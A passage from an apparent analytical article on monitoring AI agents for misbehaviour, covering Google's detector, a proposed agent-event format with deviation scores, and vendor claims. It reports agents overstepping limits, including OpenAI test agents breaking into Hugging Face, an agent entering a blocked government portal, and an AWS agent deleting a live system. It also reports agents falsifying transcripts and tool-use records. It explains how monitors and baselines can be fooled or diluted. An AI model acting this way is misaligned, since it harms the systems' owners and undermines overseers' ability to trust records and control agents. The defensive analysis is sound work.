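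A wholesale buyer compiling a price list might page through the catalogue in the same way. Whether this is abuse depends on what the company allows, which the trace may not record. A Google engineer told Help Net Security that Google is working on custom detectors, which would combine plain-language descriptions with fixed rules. Users could test these detectors on past traffic. For now, an operator with its own list of forbidden acts probably has to enforce it elsewhere.

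The 95% is the system's confidence in one finding and does not measure how often the system is right. An operator could check such scores by reviewing 100 findings rated at 95%, of which about 95 should be correct. Google Cloud's overview gives no recall, precision or false-positive rate. The most useful missing figure is the first layer's recall, because it limits the recall of the other two layers.

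Google's system analyses sessions outside the live path, so it doesn't slow the agent down but can't stop the action it is analysing. An application can retrieve the findings and block later calls when severity and probability exceed chosen limits. This could interrupt the catalogue scraping partway through, but the single email in case B would already have been sent.

The judge also needs the text of prompts and responses, so operators must record both and accept the privacy risk. The service lists only agents that send telemetry, and it doesn't analyze a listed agent until someone enables analysis.

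### A proposed common format

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a shared format for agents' records, baselines and alerts, so that products from different companies can work together. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft is not itself a standard, and its only author is Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI Ltd. The version dated 15 April 2026 expires on 17 October.

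Each event in the format has a digital signature, a sequence number and a hash of the agent's previous event. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters that previous event. If someone deletes event 14,824, the hash in event 14,825 won't match event 14,823, and a rule should report the gap. The chain can't show whether a record was true when the software signed it. The draft lets agents sign their own events, so a compromised agent could sign a false account of what it did.

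The analysing program has to keep one baseline for a recent period, for which Sharif recommends 24 hours, and another for a longer period, for which he recommends 90 days. A large difference between them is a warning sign. This is a sensible defence against gradual change, but a 90-day window moves too. With three-sigma limits, the 90-day baseline would flag case C on day 6, but it would never raise an alert if calls rose smoothly by 2 a day instead of 5. The draft also requires a signed event for every new version of the agent's code or model, so the program can distinguish announced changes from unexplained ones.

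For each event, the program computes a deviation score between 0 and 1 from a weighted combination of four components: the rate of events, the mix of event types, the choice of tool and the agreement with similar agents. Sharif leaves the weights to whoever implements the format. Their choice can greatly change the score, as the payroll reads in case E show. The number and type of events are normal, so those two components might score 0. Neither the agent nor its peers have used the tool before, so the other two might score 1.

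| Component | Case E | Equal weights | More weight on volume | More weight on choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Event rate | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Event mix | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Tool choice | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Similar agents | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Total score | | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

At an alert threshold of 0.6, only the last version catches the payroll reads, even though all three follow the draft. Implementers must disclose their weights to alert recipients, so an operator can at least find out which version it bought.

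The score combines the two families of detector by adding up weighted signals, as a rule set does, with each signal measuring a departure from a baseline. It therefore has weaknesses from both, since normal components can dilute one strong signal and unusual activity in the baseline period can distort the scale. The draft defines a score of 1 as the largest deviation during the baseline period. If that period includes a retry loop of 300 calls and the scale is linear, a later rise from 40 calls to 90 produces a rate component of only about 0.2.

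Separate detection rules describe known attack patterns, each with a severity and a recommended response. Some are ordinary rules, such as one for a failed signature, while others need a baseline, such as one for a sudden rise in the event rate.

Sharif illustrates the scheme with an invented shopping agent. It normally makes 95% of its payments through Stripe, a payment company, in amounts of around $40, and produces 8 events a minute. Hidden instructions then make it attempt payments of $5,000 to a new recipient through another payment system, with 15 events in 30 seconds. Four signs contribute to the alert:

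- The agent rarely uses this payment system.
- It has never paid this recipient before.
- The rate of events is nearly four times the usual one.
- Every event in the burst is a payment, compared with 40% normally.

The program issues a high-severity alert and recommends suspending the agent.

The rate is strong evidence. If events followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4 per half minute, 15 would be 5.5 standard deviations above the mean. But the program needs several events before it can measure a burst. If each event were a separate payment, the agent would have tried to send $75,000 in those 30 seconds. A single $5,000 payment would show only the first two signs, and the unusual payment system is weak evidence because one harmless payment in 20 doesn't go through Stripe. None of the listed checks uses the amount, which is 125 times the typical one. A hard rule that holds payments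 over $1,000 for approval would stop the first attempt. The draft reports no tests on real traces.

### What other vendors claim

CrowdStrike, a security company, sells Agent Insider Threat Detection. According to the trade publication DQ Channels, the company says the product learns the normal behaviour of both an agent and its owner, then flags departures even when no policy has been broken. Including the owner's behaviour could help with agents that work for one employee, but it would help less with a customer-support agent, whose work depends on whoever writes in.

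CrowdStrike (2026) also announced a system in which several AI agents investigate an alert together, each covering a different part of the company's network. A filter removes "noise" from the data before storage, and CrowdStrike claims that this loses nothing relevant to security. That is difficult to guarantee, because an analyst may need an ordinary call weeks later to reconstruct a slow leak like case C, and the filter may have discarded it. CrowdStrike hasn't yet released some of the features it announced, and the announcement includes no error rates.

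CrowdStrike claims elsewhere that agents produce orders of magnitude more telemetry than people or traditional applications. If so, that telemetry needs to be filtered. Even so, the company's product page for Falcon Guardian describes a service in which human analysts will make the final judgement on whether an agent's behaviour is legitimate or malicious.

Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, compared its existing rules with the stages of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Elastic claims the rules cover several stages, and it recommends using language models to sort the resulting alerts. The comparison is useful for finding gaps in a rule set, but it is much weaker evidence than an alert during the attack would have been, because Elastic chose the matching rules after the attack was public.

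### Who noticed in 2026?

During internal tests of hacking ability, agents that OpenAI was running broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The table shows how detection worked in practice, combining the dates of OpenAI's own alerts, from its August technical report, with Hugging Face's disclosure.

| Date | Who noticed | From which records | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | a security alert about scanning of its internal network | staff traced it to the test and let the test continue |
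| 5 July | OpenAI | an alert after heavy agent activity had made an internal server unavailable | staff found a serious compromise and took the server offline; tests resumed on 7 July |
| by 16 July | Hugging Face | security telemetry from its own systems | it responded to the intrusion and disclosed it |
| 19 July | OpenAI | an alert about unusual identity-related requests | staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
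| 20 July | OpenAI | stolen credentials that matched those in Hugging Face's investigation | the two companies connected their cases |

Hugging Face noticed the breach first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so the delay was at most about five days. In the company's layered system, according to SecurityBrief UK, a language model separated significant signals in the security telemetry from routine activity, and the combination of several signals revealed the attack. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct events from a log of more than 17,000 entries.

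OpenAI's alert on 19 July came eight days after its agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's systems. The alert concerned later activity inside OpenAI's own network, and nothing yet connected it to Hugging Face. This broadly fits iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, in which unnamed sources said that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained.

But OpenAI had its first alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. The on-call staff investigated and correctly identified the source, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. The run passed the first layers of the filters above and was dropped at the last one. This may have been an easy mistake, since a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like hacking. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company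 missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning and tool calls. It claims its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its methods after studying the incident, and it doesn't say how many false alerts the monitor produces. Another alert might not have helped much, given what happened to the one on 27 June.

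The change in procedure seems more important. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June, the default was to continue the test unless someone found a reason to stop it. The new default will probably prevent some harm, but it will also interrupt harmless work whenever a false alert is hard to explain.

OpenAI's detection times are all self-reported. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour but not the company's response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its monitors read.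 These statements could both be true if the monitors use a separate record. Either way, a judge needs a record that the agent can't edit, such as one from a gateway.

The volume of material was also a problem for METR, which had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents. Its investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A detector that scores one run at a time would have trouble recognising a joint effort by hundreds of agents.

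According to the AI Incident Database, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly entered non-public areas of an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. Australian officials said it accessed non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, but wasn't known to have accessed personal Medicare information. OpenAI notified the Australian government, which suggests the company noticed first. The database's summary doesn't identify the records that led to the discovery or give its date, so we can't use the summary to calculate how long detection took. The portal had reportedly blocked the agent several times. A hard rule that flags repeated refusals followed by a successful request would work well for an agent's operator, because both appear in the agent's own telemetry.

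### Harm that looks normal

Rules and baselines can both miss an agent that has always misbehaved. Sharif acknowledges that his system "cannot detect Agent behaviour that is permanently within baseline but intrinsically malicious". If the agent in case E had read payroll files every day since its release, the reads would look normal against its history, but a rule based on the agent's job description would still catch them.

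A stranger who poses as an account holder and asks for the address on file is harder to detect, because the agent makes hundreds of such lookups. An LLM judge that read the conversation might detect a missing identity check. But if the stranger answered the identity questions correctly, the whole record could be identical to that of a genuine request.

When harmful and harmless runs leave the same records, a detector has to flag both at the same rate. Its recall on those runs equals its false-positive rate. If they make up a share q of all harmful runs, the best possible recall overall is

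recall = (1 − q) + q × F

where F is the false-positive rate. With q at 30% and F at 1%, even a detector that catches every other harmful run has a recall of only about 70%. Better weights, longer histories and a more capable judge can't change this, because the difference isn't in the records.

For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 experts about how to detect AI systems operating outside human control. The paper rates continuous activity at an inhuman pace as a poor signal because it is easy to mimic. The experts preferred over-thoroughness, where a system does far more than its task requires. This signal would fit case C, in which the agent copies more customer records than it needs, even on days when it makes an ordinary number of calls. To measure over-thoroughness, the operator has to know roughly how many records each task should take.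 The paper is mainly about detection from public information, and Bollinger and colleagues say they haven't validated their methods on real incidents.

They also describe a coding agent at AWS that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025, then deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. They present this as a system "working as designed". I think it belongs in a different category from the stranger's request, because a hard rule requiring approval to delete a live system could have prevented it.

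They also found that as an agent proves useful, its operators, who form the last layer, review its work less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. The person's 90% rate in the earlier table could therefore fall over time without any change in the telemetry. Planted test cases would reveal the drop if the operator kept using them after the first few months.

When harm leaves normal records, the operator needs evidence from outside those records. In the address example, the company could notify the account holder at a known phone number whenever the agent reveals an address. The notice wouldn't prevent the first disclosure, but if the customer replied that they had never asked for the address, the company could tell that run apart from the hundreds of others.
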